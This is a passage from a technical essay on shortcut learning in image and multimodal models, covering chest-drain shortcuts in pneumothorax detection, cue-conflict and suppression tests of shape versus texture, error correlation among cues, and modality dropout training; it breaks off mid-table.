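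The first result for glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve, was more reassuring. Doctors look for signs of it in the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, especially the size of the disc's central cup relative to the disc. On Chákṣu, a set of 1,345 photographs of the retina, networks trained and tested without the disc had an AUC of 0.58, compared with 0.78 for those given only the disc. Sourget and colleagues then enlarged the mask only in photographs of one class. Even the smallest enlargement raised the disc-only network's AUC to 1.0. The network was therefore sensitive to the apparent size of the disc, which does not indicate glaucoma on its own. Masking can show that a region is sufficient, but not which property of the region the network used.

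A sufficient cue is therefore not necessarily legitimate, and a developer who spread a model's reliance over everything that predicts the label in PadChest would train it to use the edges of the image. But discarding everything outside the lungs would be excessive. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that models trained on cropped lungs did slightly worse on British patients than those trained on full images, and attributes this to the loss of shortcuts such as annotations. Miao, Rehman and colleagues (2025) found that some of the lost information may be legitimate. When they masked X-rays tightly around the lungs, their networks became worse at detecting five abnormalities, and a looser mask that kept the surrounding tissue recovered part of the lost performance.

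### Detecting pneumothorax without the drain

Developers can name the chest drain as a cue, so they can measure its contribution directly. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* (Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues, 2022) tested CheXNet, an X-ray classifier, on 6,258 X-rays of patients lying on their backs. Chest drains appeared in 73% of the patients with pneumothorax and 13% of those without. A rule that looked only for a drain would have an AUC of (0.73 + 0.87)/2 = 0.80. CheXNet, which had the whole image, did about as well, scoring between 0.72 and 0.82 depending on the size of the pneumothorax.

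Rudolph and colleagues then compared pneumothorax patients who had no tube with healthy patients who had one. CheXNet's AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.59, and it was 0.55 for the largest collapses, which are normally the easiest to see. When only the sick patients had tubes, the AUC was between 0.80 and 0.88. If CheXNet had relied only on the tube, its AUC in the first comparison would have been near 0, because the healthy patients would all have scored higher than the sick ones. A value near 0.5 means that the tube and the appearance of the lung had roughly equal and opposite effects.

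The lung contains enough information for the diagnosis. On 563 emergency X-rays without tubes, radiology residents reached a combined AUC of 0.96, while CheXNet reached 0.72. Networks can learn the same signs. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) excluded every image with a drain from training and testing, and its two systems reached AUCs of 0.940 and 0.979. Doctors had marked the position of each pneumothorax in the training images. On the test images, the systems' markings matched the reference at least as well as two doctors' markings matched each other, which makes it unlikely that the systems relied on some other shortcut.

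Larger models have not removed the problem. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, tested eight foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad data for adaptation to many tasks. On the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, a classifier built on the model MedImageInsights detected 97% of those with a tube and 50% of those without. Retraining the whole network raised the second figure to 72%, but none of the other seven models exceeded 60%. Li and colleagues describe the initial results without tubes as no better than guessing. That depends on the false alarm rate, however, since a detector that finds half of the cases and flags only a tenth of healthy patients is much better than chance. (One of their tables labels the same figures as AUCs, but a group that contains only sick patients has no AUC.)

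Some comparisons can hide a model's use of the drain. In Oakden-Rayner and colleagues' study, a DenseNet-121 had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found a gap of only 0.840 to 0.812 for a classifier built on MedCLIP, a model trained on X-rays and medical text. If they calculated each AUC within one group, as is usual for subgroup scores, the patients being compared either all had drains or all lacked them. The drain could then neither help nor hurt the model's performance, however heavily the model relied on it. The crossed comparison that Rudolph and colleagues used avoids this problem.

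All of these tests depend on knowing which images contain a drain. Kina and Petersen trained a network to detect drains and kept only the images with scores in the highest or lowest tenth. The network's AUC was 0.84 on a balanced test set of 60 images. Pedersen and colleagues also used automatic labels for patients without pneumothorax. When they checked five of the images themselves, they found drains in three that were labelled as having none. In addition, 46% of all their test images without pneumothorax were labelled as having a drain, compared with 13% in Rudolph and colleagues' hand-labelled data. A developer should therefore check a sample of cue labels by eye before trusting a small difference between groups.

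### When a cue is present but the model may not use it

A cue can be present in the input, and even in a model's internal representation, without affecting the answer. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) predicted patients' sex from the internal representations of six medical models, with AUCs of up to 0.98. They point out that this does not show that the models use sex to make a diagnosis. Their results on chest drains came closer to testing whether the models use a cue, since five of the six detected pneumothorax better when the patients with pneumothorax had drains.

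In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied this distinction to six sets of multiple-choice medical questions with images, 7,706 questions in all. They gave models different parts of each question, then built a set of 1,000 questions that were harder to answer without the image.

| What the model receives | Accuracy on the six original sets | Accuracy on the filtered set |
|---|---|---|
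| Image, question and options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

On the original questions, the text alone was nearly sufficient. This is not necessarily a fault, because a doctor would also use the patient's history, but it means that a high score on these questions is weak evidence that a model can read medical images. The 5.2% accuracy on the filtered set is far below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, probably because the filtering favoured questions that models had answered wrongly without the image.

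These results show which inputs can produce the right answer, but not which ones a model uses when all are available. To test this, Wang, Zhang and colleagues changed one cue at a time. In 306 questions, the right option was conspicuously longer or more specific than the others. Editing the options to remove this difference, while keeping the medical content and the right answer, lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points. Models chose the edited wrong options 9.5 points more often and the untouched wrong options 2.9 points less often. If the edits had only made the questions harder overall, errors should have risen for the untouched options too. The new wording may still have made some wrong options more plausible for reasons other than length or specificity.

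Models' explanations did not reliably show how much they relied on a cue. When the researchers removed arrows, circles and similar marks from 200 images, some models that had often mentioned the marks lost little accuracy. Others lost more, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, whose accuracy fell by 3.75 points. The researchers also had to judge medical devices question by question, because a question may be about the device itself, such as a chest tube. Of 1,347 candidate cases with devices or other traces of treatment, the audit confirmed only nine as shortcuts and left 48 as borderline.

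### Testing whether the errors are independent

The requirement that cues be both sufficient and independent comes from Blum and Mitchell's co-training, in which two classifiers, one for each view, supply labels for each other. If both classifiers make the same mistakes, the labels reinforce those errors instead of correcting them.

To test independence, a developer runs the single-cue models on the same held-out cases and records which ones each model gets wrong. The developer then separates the cases by their true class and calculates the correlation between the errors within each class. If models A and B are wrong with probabilities p_A and p_B, and both are wrong with probability p_AB, the correlation is

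ρ = (p_AB − p_A p_B) / √(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)).

Suppose each model misses 10% of sick patients. Then ρ is 0 if both miss the same patient in 1% of cases, and 0.5 if they do so in 5.5% of cases.

Pooling the classes can make two models' errors correlated even when they are uncorrelated within each class. Suppose half the patients are sick, and two models each miss 30% of the sick patients, independently of each other, but never raise a false alarm. Over all patients, each model is wrong in 15% of cases and both are wrong in 4.5%, which gives a correlation of 0.18. If one model made all its errors on sick patients and the other made all its errors on healthy ones, with the same overall error rates, the correlation would be −0.18.

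The test needs many errors to be reliable. If two models each miss 20 of 200 sick patients and their errors are independent, the expected number of shared misses is two. Four shared misses would give a correlation of 0.11, but could easily occur by chance. The developer should also repeat the test for each hospital or scanner.

Reasoning about causes cannot replace this measurement. In Li and colleagues' data, 77% of patients with collapses in the smallest quarter had a drain, compared with 71% in the largest. Doctors are less likely to drain small collapses, so one would expect the drain and the lung edge to fail together on them, but many of these X-rays probably show lungs that a drain had already partly re-expanded.

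### The effective number of cues

If k cues are equally accurate and each pair has the same error correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k times the variance for a single cue. For independent cues, it would be 1/k. The correlated cues are therefore worth

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten cues with an error correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8. However many cues a developer adds, the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

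| Error correlation | Three cues are worth | Ten cues are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | None |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers have applied this formula to panels of language models that judge the work of other models, treating each judge as a cue. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the mean error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports mean correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 between judges, at which a panel of any size would be worth at most two independent judges.

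Choosing judges that look different only partly reduces their shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) found a mean error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a lower correlation, 0.21, and were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, but changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate their shared errors. Two cues from different parts of an image, or even from different instruments, may also share more errors than their origins suggest.

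The effective number describes the variance of an average and does not determine how often a majority vote is right. In the earlier examples of three cues with shared errors, the vote was right in 94.2% of cases when a common cause made all three fail together, but in only 85% when the cues failed in pairs. Yet the effective number was slightly higher for the cues that failed in pairs (1.59 compared with 1.54). A developer who plans to combine cues by voting should also count how often most of them are wrong together.

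### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

Accuracy and error correlations don't show how the information about the answer is divided between the cues. Partial information decomposition, which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, is an attempt to measure this division. For two cues, it splits the information into four parts: redundant information, which either cue supplies alone; information unique to the first cue; information unique to the second; and synergistic information, which is available only from both together. *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) illustrates synergy with two letters, one containing an encrypted message and the other explaining how to decrypt it. Neither letter reveals the message alone. If both contained the unencrypted message, the information would be redundant.

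Write R for the redundant part, U₁ and U₂ for the unique parts and S for the synergistic part. Standard information theory gives three equations:

information from cue 1 = R + U₁

information from cue 2 = R + U₂

information from both cues = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

With four unknowns, the equations do not have a unique solution. For example, two cues might each be right in 90% of cases, with independent errors and equal numbers of sick and healthy patients. Each cue then supplies 0.53 bits about the diagnosis, and together they supply 0.74. If none of the parts is negative, the same data fit any R from 0.32 to 0.53 bits. If R is 0.32, each cue has 0.21 bits of unique information and there is no synergy. If R is 0.53, neither cue has any unique information and the synergy is 0.21 bits.

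A fourth equation has to come from a definition of redundancy, and researchers do not agree on one. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches since 2010. Williams and Beer's original measure can assign redundant information to sources that seem to have nothing in common. For example, if the two sources are independent coin tosses and the target is the pair of results, it assigns them one bit. Later researchers proposed properties that a better measure should have, then proved that no measure can satisfy all of them. Some measures allow negative parts, which their proponents interpret as misinformation. The number of parts also grows quickly, from four with two cues to 18 with three and 166 with four.

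Without choosing a measure, a developer can still estimate how much information each cue provides alone and how much both provide together, and the results are sometimes conclusive. If a model performs at chance with either cue alone but gives the right answer with both, all the information is synergistic. Neither cue can then replace the other, so training with some inputs missing, such as one of several MRI sequences, cannot make the model answer from what remains.

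## Measuring which cues an image model uses

Training models on one cue at a time shows what information the data contain. To find out which cues an existing model uses, researchers change the cues in its test images and measure how its predictions change across a dataset. Different versions of this test can give conflicting results for the same kind of network. ResNet-50, a standard image network, depends mainly on texture according to one test and mainly on shape according to another.

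### Cue conflict

The best-known test sets two cues against each other. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) applied it to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which scan an image with small filters. The networks were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The researchers used style transfer, which repaints one image in the style of another, to give objects from 16 categories the texture of a different category. One image had the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. Counting only answers that matched one of the two categories, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, one of the CNNs.

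Geirhos and colleagues also tried silhouettes and line drawings, which contain shape but little texture. The networks did much worse than people, but this could be because the networks had never seen such images in training. The conflict images looked more like photographs, although many were hard for both people and networks to recognise.

A conflict image shows only which cue a network prefers, because its shape and texture come from different categories. Suppose a network adds 3.0 to a category's score for the right shape and 3.1 for the right texture. It follows the texture in every conflict, as would a network that ignored shape completely. Yet on an ordinary photograph, the first network could lose either cue and still give the right answer.

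Weakening the cues by degrees makes a conflict test more informative. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, gave four models a question with a text passage that supported one answer and an image that supported another. They blurred the image and replaced words in the passage, and also measured how strongly each source favoured an answer when the model had only that source. They then predicted the model's preference when it had both:

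log-odds of the text's answer = prior log-odds + w₁ × evidence from text + w₂ × evidence from image

The two weights were fitted on cases with at most one degraded source. On new examples in which both sources could be degraded, the formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation in the models' preferences, compared with 45% to 61% for a rule that followed only the stronger source. The models were therefore probably combining both sources, even when the final answer matched only one.

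### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) that the original conflict test favoured texture in networks and shape in people. Style transfer carries over colours and small shapes along with the texture and spreads them across the background as well as the object. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed each category's outline.

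They instead ran deletion tests on ordinary images. They chose 50 images for each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. To suppress shape, they cut each image into squares and shuffled them. A 3 × 3 grid disrupts the overall outline (global shape), while a 6 × 6 grid also breaks up the object's parts (local shape). They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges, and colour by converting the images to greyscale. Twenty people saw each image for a fifth of a second, and nobody saw two versions of the same image.

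The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
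| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost 72% of its accuracy without local shape, but only about 20% without texture and 8% without colour. Burgert and colleagues conclude that standard CNNs rely mainly on local shape. The same architecture kept far more accuracy without local shape after longer training with more varied images, so the dependence is not built into the architecture. But modern training did not help EfficientNet. CLIP, which learned from images paired with text, came closest to people.

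The shuffled images still contained texture and colour, but these cues could not make up for the lost shape in the basic ResNet-50. Another experiment, on everyday photographs, suppressed two cues at once, isolating the third. Accuracy was highest with only shape left, lower with only texture, and close to chance with only colour.

The pattern was different for other kinds of image. On the full ImageNet dataset, a basic ResNet-50 kept an average of 24% of its accuracy per class without local shape and 62% without texture. Removing colour caused a large drop in accuracy on most of the medical datasets, which included skin lesions, blood cells and tissue slides, but not on chest X-rays, which are already grey. Removing texture caused a large drop on all five satellite datasets, and removing colour caused a noticeable one. Fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline.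 A developer therefore cannot assume that a network will use the same cues in a new domain.

To compare datasets with different numbers of classes, Burgert and colleagues corrected for guessing:

retained accuracy = (accuracy after suppression − chance) / (original accuracy − chance)

Correcting for chance matters most for yes-or-no diagnoses, where guessing is right 50% of the time. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, the model keeps 78% of its raw accuracy but only half of its accuracy above chance.

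### Preference and sensitivity

A model's preference is the cue it follows when two cues conflict, and its sensitivity is how well it recognises each cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that the usual conflict score doesn't separate the two. The score is the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. A model that identifies the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% therefore scores 80% shape, the same as a model that identifies the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%.

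Restricting the permitted answers can also distort the result. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, a test that allows only "cat" and "dog" counts its answer as "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed all the ImageNet labels, CNNs on average identified the shape in 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%.

The replacement, REFINED-BIAS, uses cleaner shape and texture images from 20 categories, ten with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures. Each cue has its own sensitivity score, the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the correct label in the model's full list of predictions. A correct label scores 1 in first place, 1/2 in second and 1/100 in hundredth.

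The researchers compared 32 ResNet-50 models trained in different ways. Mixed augmentation, which blends pairs of training images or masks parts of them, made the models more sensitive to both shape and texture. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny deliberate changes to an image, did not increase sensitivity to either. Yet on the older conflict test, adversarial training appeared to increase shape preference more than methods designed to teach shape. Models that were more sensitive to each cue also tended to be more accurate on ImageNet.

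High scores on both cues don't establish that a model uses them redundantly, because the shape and texture categories are different. The model could recognise clocks only by shape and strawberries only by texture.

### Matching the strength of suppression

The result of a suppression test also depends on how much of each cue the test removes. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, shuffling a 6 × 6 grid left 18% of the shape information, while the smoothing filter left 52% of the texture information. The loss without shape may therefore be larger partly because shuffling removed more of its cue than smoothing did.

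Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two interventions on a common scale. Using simple image features that did not come from the networks under test, they calculated how far apart the categories were relative to the spread within each category. Their index is

degradation = 1 − separation after suppression / separation before.

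Researchers blurred images to suppress texture and warped them to suppress shape, then compared accuracy at similar levels of degradation. For example, if the separation falls from 2 to 1, the degradation is 0.5. All five CNNs lost more accuracy on the blurred images than on the warped ones, which suggests that they relied more on texture.

Jiang and colleagues changed the transformations as well as the scale, so matching alone may not explain the reversal. Blur also damages shape. In their representative setting, it reduced one measure of edge structure to 57% of its original value, so some of the accuracy lost to blur may come from missing edges.

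Versions of ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet have thus produced four different results:

| Test | Result | Apparent main cue |
|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict, Geirhos and colleagues | Chose shape 22% of the time, texture 78% | Texture |
| Shuffling and smoothing, Burgert and colleagues | Kept 28% of accuracy without local shape, 80% without texture | Local shape |
| Separate sensitivities, Kim and colleagues | Texture made up 49% of combined sensitivity | Neither |
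| Blurring and warping, representative settings, Jiang and colleagues | Kept 64% when blurred, 72% when warped | Texture, slightly |

### Making the cues equally predictive

In ordinary photographs, a network may rely on one cue more than others because it predicts the label better. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ruled out this explanation in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* by training networks on images in which several cues each predicted the class perfectly. They then tested the networks on images that combined the cues in new ways. For example, if small objects were always class 1 in training, triangles class 2 and blue objects class 3, the class a network assigns to a small blue triangle shows which cue it relies on.

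With colour, scale, shape and orientation available, all three types of network followed colour almost every time. Two of them scored 33% on each of the other cues, which is chance for three classes. When Scimeca and colleagues left colour out, the networks followed scale instead. On photographs of faces, the networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age. The order for the coloured shapes fits simplicity bias. A network with about 1,200 parameters could learn colour, while scale needed 4,600 and shape 17,600. Even a network with 273,000 parameters did not fully learn orientation.

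The face networks also classified new images perfectly when the cues agreed. Their use of the three listed cues could not fully explain this, so they probably used a fourth cue as well.

Scimeca and colleagues proved that no model can score perfectly on two cues in this test, because the cues require different answers. Like other conflict tests, the test therefore shows which cue a network relies on, but not whether the network could use another if the first were missing.

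Other experiments vary how reliable the cues are. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) found that a network favoured the simpler of two equally available cues, but also used the more abstract one when the simpler cue was sometimes wrong. When two cues are correlated, even an ideal classifier may use both, so Hermann and colleagues measure a network's bias by subtracting the ideal classifier's reliance from the network's.

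In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined conflict and suppression tests. They laid textures over photographs from ten classes and varied how often the texture matched the object in training. They trained simple classifiers on features from fixed image networks and on raw pixels. The table shows average results.

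| Texture matched the object in training | Accuracy when cues conflict | Accuracy without the texture | Followed texture with object suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 56.9% | 65.9% | 10.7% |
| 75% | 44.9% | 62.7% | 48.0% |
| 100% | 11.4% | 35.6% | 83.7% |

At 75%, the classifiers had learned to use both cues. They could often identify the object without the texture, and they followed the texture far more often than chance when the object was almost invisible. At 100%, they still identified the object correctly in 35.6% of cases without the texture, although the conflict test alone would suggest that they had learned almost nothing about the objects.

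Further training can quickly change these results. In a separate experiment, Park and colleagues trained entire networks on images with uninformative textures, and the networks were 30.5% accurate when the cues conflicted. After one pass through data in which texture was a strong shortcut, accuracy fell to 4.7%. Developers should therefore measure reliance again after every round of fine-tuning.

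### Removing a cue partway through the computation

Researchers can also remove a cue inside the network, after its first layers have processed the image. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, ran a classifier on an image with a cue, such as the background behind a bird, and on a matched image without it. At one layer at a time, they replaced the features at the cue's original location with those from the cue-free run, then let the rest of the network finish the computation. The share of the cue's effect that this removed is

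W = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score without the cue).

Suppose the predicted class scores 5 with the cue and 2 without it. If replacing the features at an early layer lowers the score to 2.3, W is 0.9, and the replacement has removed most of the cue's effect. If the same replacement at a late layer lowers the score only to 4.7, W is 0.1.

The replacement lost most of its effect at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and architecture. Wang and Lu found such a lasting loss in 86% to 93% of the cases they examined. Before the effect faded, the differences caused by the cue had usually begun to spread to other parts of the image representation, which the replacement didn't change. The classifier therefore kept using information from the cue after the researchers removed it from its original location.

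A broader intervention might still remove the cue's influence. But a developer who replaced only the local features at a late layer could wrongly conclude that the model had never used the cue. Removing the cue from the input is a safer way to measure total reliance.

### A procedure for measuring reliance

A developer who has listed the cues can measure reliance in four steps:

1. Suppress each cue separately in the input, at several strengths, and measure how much accuracy above chance remains.
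2. Keep each cue alone and suppress the others.
3. Repeat the tests with control images that look similarly altered but still contain the cue.
4. Put the cues in conflict to see which one the model prefers.

A model that depends on a single cue scores close to chance when that cue is removed, loses little accuracy when any other is removed, and follows that cue when cues conflict. If accuracy stays high whichever cue is removed, the isolation tests show whether several of the listed cues are each enough on their own. If none is, the model may be combining them or using a cue the developer has not listed.

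The control images matter because suppression can make an image unlike anything in the training data. Burgert and colleagues tested this by drawing the grid lines from shuffled images onto intact ones. With an 8 × 8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 7% of its accuracy on shuffled images and 54% on intact images with the lines. The lines alone caused about half as large a loss as shuffling did, although they also interrupted some of the object's edges. The modern ResNet-50 and another recent CNN, ConvNeXtV2, looked equally dependent on shape when the images were shuffled, keeping 34% and 35% of their accuracy. With only the lines added, the ResNet kept 55% and ConvNeXtV2 kept 91%, so the unfamiliar lines may explain much more of the ResNet's loss than of ConvNeXtV2's.

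For a chest X-ray, a developer could paint over the drain and, as a control, paint over a strip of the same size elsewhere. If both changes reduce accuracy equally, the result is not evidence that the model uses the drain. Even with good controls, an average over the dataset can hide the fact that a model uses one cue for some patients and a different cue for others. Only tests on individual predictions can detect this.

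## Training with cues hidden at random

If a model depends on one cue, a developer can hide that cue in some of the training examples, so the model must answer from the remaining evidence. This restores the learning signal that gradient starvation removes. In the earlier pneumothorax example, a network that had learned the drain reached a logit of 4, which left a signal of 0.018 for learning the lung edge. When a neutral placeholder covers the drain, the logit falls to about 0 and the signal returns to 0.5. Hiding the drain in 20% of the images raises the average signal to 0.8 × 0.018 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.114, about six times as much.

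Without such training, a model that loses an input can do worse than one that never had it. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared models in 27 combinations of architecture and dataset by F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. In 26 of them, models trained and tested on text and images scored highest, models trained and tested on text alone came second, and models trained on both but tested on text alone came last. Removing the image lowered the score by an average of 4.74 points and by as much as 20.29.

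Sui and colleagues also trained three models to predict whether an image supports a statement, using both complete inputs and inputs without the image. For a model that mixes text and image closely, this raised the score without the image by 13.57 points and lowered the score on complete inputs by 0.94. The other two models gained 2.16 and 4.41 points without the image and lost 1.40 and 0.53 on complete inputs.

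### From worst-case to random deletion

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained classifiers to withstand the most damaging deletion possible. Their classifier adds up a contribution from each feature, and its loss is zero once the total on the correct side reaches 1. For every training example, an imagined opponent sets to zero the K features that contribute most to the right answer. Training then minimises

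loss = max(0, 1 − total contribution of the surviving features).

Suppose three features contribute 2, 0 and 0, for a total of 2. If the opponent deletes the first feature, the total falls to 0 and the loss is 1. If each feature contributes 2/3 instead, deleting any one leaves a total of 4/3 and the loss is still 0. Training against the opponent therefore penalizes relying on one feature.

Globerson and Roweis rejected random deletion because nobody knows in advance how features will go missing. They tested their method on pairs of handwritten digits, training on 50 images of each digit and then deleting up to 150 of the 784 pixels at random. Its error rose more slowly than a standard classifier's as more pixels were deleted. The best K, the number of pixels the opponent deletes in training, was well below the number missing in the test, because deletions chosen by an opponent do much more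 damage than random ones. For example, the best K was about 25 for telling 4 from 7 with 50 pixels missing.

van der Maaten, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Marginalizing Corrupted Features*, planned for average deletion instead. They calculated the expected loss over every possible pattern of missing features, which is equivalent to training on infinitely many damaged copies of the data. For a linear model with squared loss, the result has a simple form. If training deletes each feature with probability q and scales up the survivors to keep the average input the same, then

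expected loss = (sum of contributions − target)² + q/(1 − q) × sum of squared contributions.

The sum in the last term is 1 if one cue supplies the whole contribution of 1, and 1/2 if two cues supply half each, so the formula favours spreading reliance across cues.

Random deletion also removes the advantage of larger cues. In the earlier example of two perfect cues, one ten times larger than the other, the preference for small weights gave the larger cue 100/101 of the prediction. Random deletion would give each cue half, because it penalises contributions instead of weights.

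This method reduced the errors of three types of classifier by 40%, 47% and 60% on the full set of handwritten digits with half the pixels missing. The best of them, which used logistic loss, made fewer errors than Globerson and Roweis's method at every level of deletion. Van der Maaten and colleagues concluded that training for the average case is better than training for the worst. But they deleted pixels at random in both training and testing, and the two methods used different loss functions. Worst-case training might still do better against a spammer who avoids the words a filter relies on.

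### Pixels, internal units and whole modalities

Deleting random pixels doesn't hide a cue that covers many of them. If a chest drain covers 500 pixels and training deletes half of the image's pixels at random, about 250 pixels of the drain remain, so the model can still rely on it.

Standard dropout zeroes random units inside the network. Its inventors wanted to prevent units from becoming useful only in combination with particular other units, according to *Dropout as a Regularizer of Interaction Effects* (Lengerich, Xing and Caruana, 2020). Dropout does not reliably hide a cue, because many units may carry information about the drain and one unit may respond to several cues.

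Modality dropout hides a whole input, such as one MRI sequence or a clinical note, so the model has to use the others. It works best for spreading reliance when each cue arrives in a separate input. If several cues share an image, the developer needs a mask that covers only one of them. This is possible for a drain, but the lung edge and the missing lung markings are hard to mask separately because they lie side by side.

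### Hiding the strongest modality most often

The simplest form of modality dropout hides every modality at the same fixed rate. Nizam, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapKO*, adjust the rates during training so that the model loses its most useful modality most often. At regular intervals, their method repeats three steps:

1. Test the current model on validation data with every subset of the modalities, using placeholders for the rest.
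2. Calculate each modality's Shapley value, which is the average improvement from adding it, taken over every order in which the modalities could be added.
3. Set a higher hiding rate for modalities with high Shapley values.

They tested the method on detecting prostate cancer from three kinds of MRI image: T2-weighted (T2w) images, which show anatomy; diffusion-weighted images (DWI), which reflect how freely water moves in the tissue; and apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC) maps, which are calculated from diffusion images. The table gives the mean AUC and standard deviation over five different splits of the data into training and test sets (folds).

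| Available images | Ordinary training | Fixed-rate hiding | ShapKO |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2w | 0.656 ± 0.127 | 0.685 ± 0.048 | 0.663 ± 0.067 |
| ADC | 0.732 ± 0.084 | 0.738 ± 0.095 | 0.739 ± 0.143 |
| DWI | 0.773 ± 0.157 | 0.818 ± 0.055 | 0.842 ± 0.055 |
| T2w and ADC | 0.747 ± 0.082 | 0.765 ± 0.070 | 0.775 ± 0.113 |
| T2w and DWI | 0.777 ± 0.150 | 0.824 ± 0.045 | 0.855 ± 0.036 |
| ADC and DWI | 0.831 ± 0.025 | 0.839 ± 0.040 | 0.878 ± 0.038 |
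| All three | 0.831 ± 0.026 | 0.840 ± 0.038 | 0.887 ± 0.029 |

The scores for ordinary training can illustrate one update. With all three modalities hidden, the AUC is 0.5. The modalities can be added in six orders. DWI comes first in two of them and raises the AUC by 0.273. It follows T2w alone in one order and adds 0.121, follows ADC alone in another and adds 0.099, and comes last in two and adds 0.084. DWI's Shapley value is the average of these six improvements, 0.156. The Shapley values for ADC and T2w are 0.120 and 0.055.

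The method then subtracts the smallest value from all three and divides by the total, which gives weights of 0.607 for DWI, 0.393 for ADC and 0 for T2w. The new hiding rate is

rate = base rate × (weight / average weight)^δ,

kept between a lower and an upper limit. The base rate is 1 − 0.5^(1/3) = 20.6%, at which half the examples would keep all three modalities. The average weight is 1/3. With δ = 0.5 and limits of 2% and 30%, the new rates are 27.8% for DWI, 22.4% for ADC and 2% for T2w. The weakest modality always ends up at the lower limit, because the subtraction leaves it with a weight of zero.

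With all three modalities available, ShapKO's AUC was 0.056 higher than that of ordinary training, about twice the standard deviation across folds. Fixed-rate hiding raised AUC by only 0.009, well within the variation. With T2w alone, ShapKO's AUC was 0.663 and ordinary training's was 0.656, no clear difference given the spread. The T2w-only case matters in practice because a failed diffusion scan can make both DWI and ADC unusable.

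ShapKO had a higher mean than ordinary training for every subset, but the table does not show that it reduced dependence on the strongest modality. Removing DWI from the full set lowered the AUC by 0.084 after ordinary training, 0.075 after fixed-rate hiding and 0.112 after ShapKO. The ShapKO model had the highest AUC with the full set, and it still scored slightly higher than the others without DWI.

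The method also needs much more computation when there are many modalities, since it has to test 8 subsets of three modalities but 1,024 subsets of ten. Nizam and colleagues point out that it optimises the average over subsets, so it may neglect the worst case or the combinations most often missing in clinics.

### Separating the training method from the architecture

Engineers often build redundant parts into a system to help it tolerate failures. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (Kurosawa, 2026) compared this approach with hiding inputs during training. The task was to detect events such as small earthquakes and machine faults from eight channels of sensor data. The main network, CEPHALON, had eight parallel processing arms and three output heads. During training, a method called sensor dropout set each channel to zero with a probability of 20%.

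With four of the eight channels missing, the network's AUC was 0.982 with sensor dropout and 0.741 without it. Both versions scored about 1.000 on complete inputs, so dropout did not measurably reduce performance there. Two simple convolutional networks trained in the same way did just as well with four channels missing, scoring 0.986 and 0.993. With only one channel left, however, no network exceeded 0.75, so the training had not taught them to answer reliably from any single channel.

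Kurosawa then added noise with about three times the power of the signal, and removed sensor dropout and redundancy in turn:

| Network | AUC under heavy noise |
|---|---|
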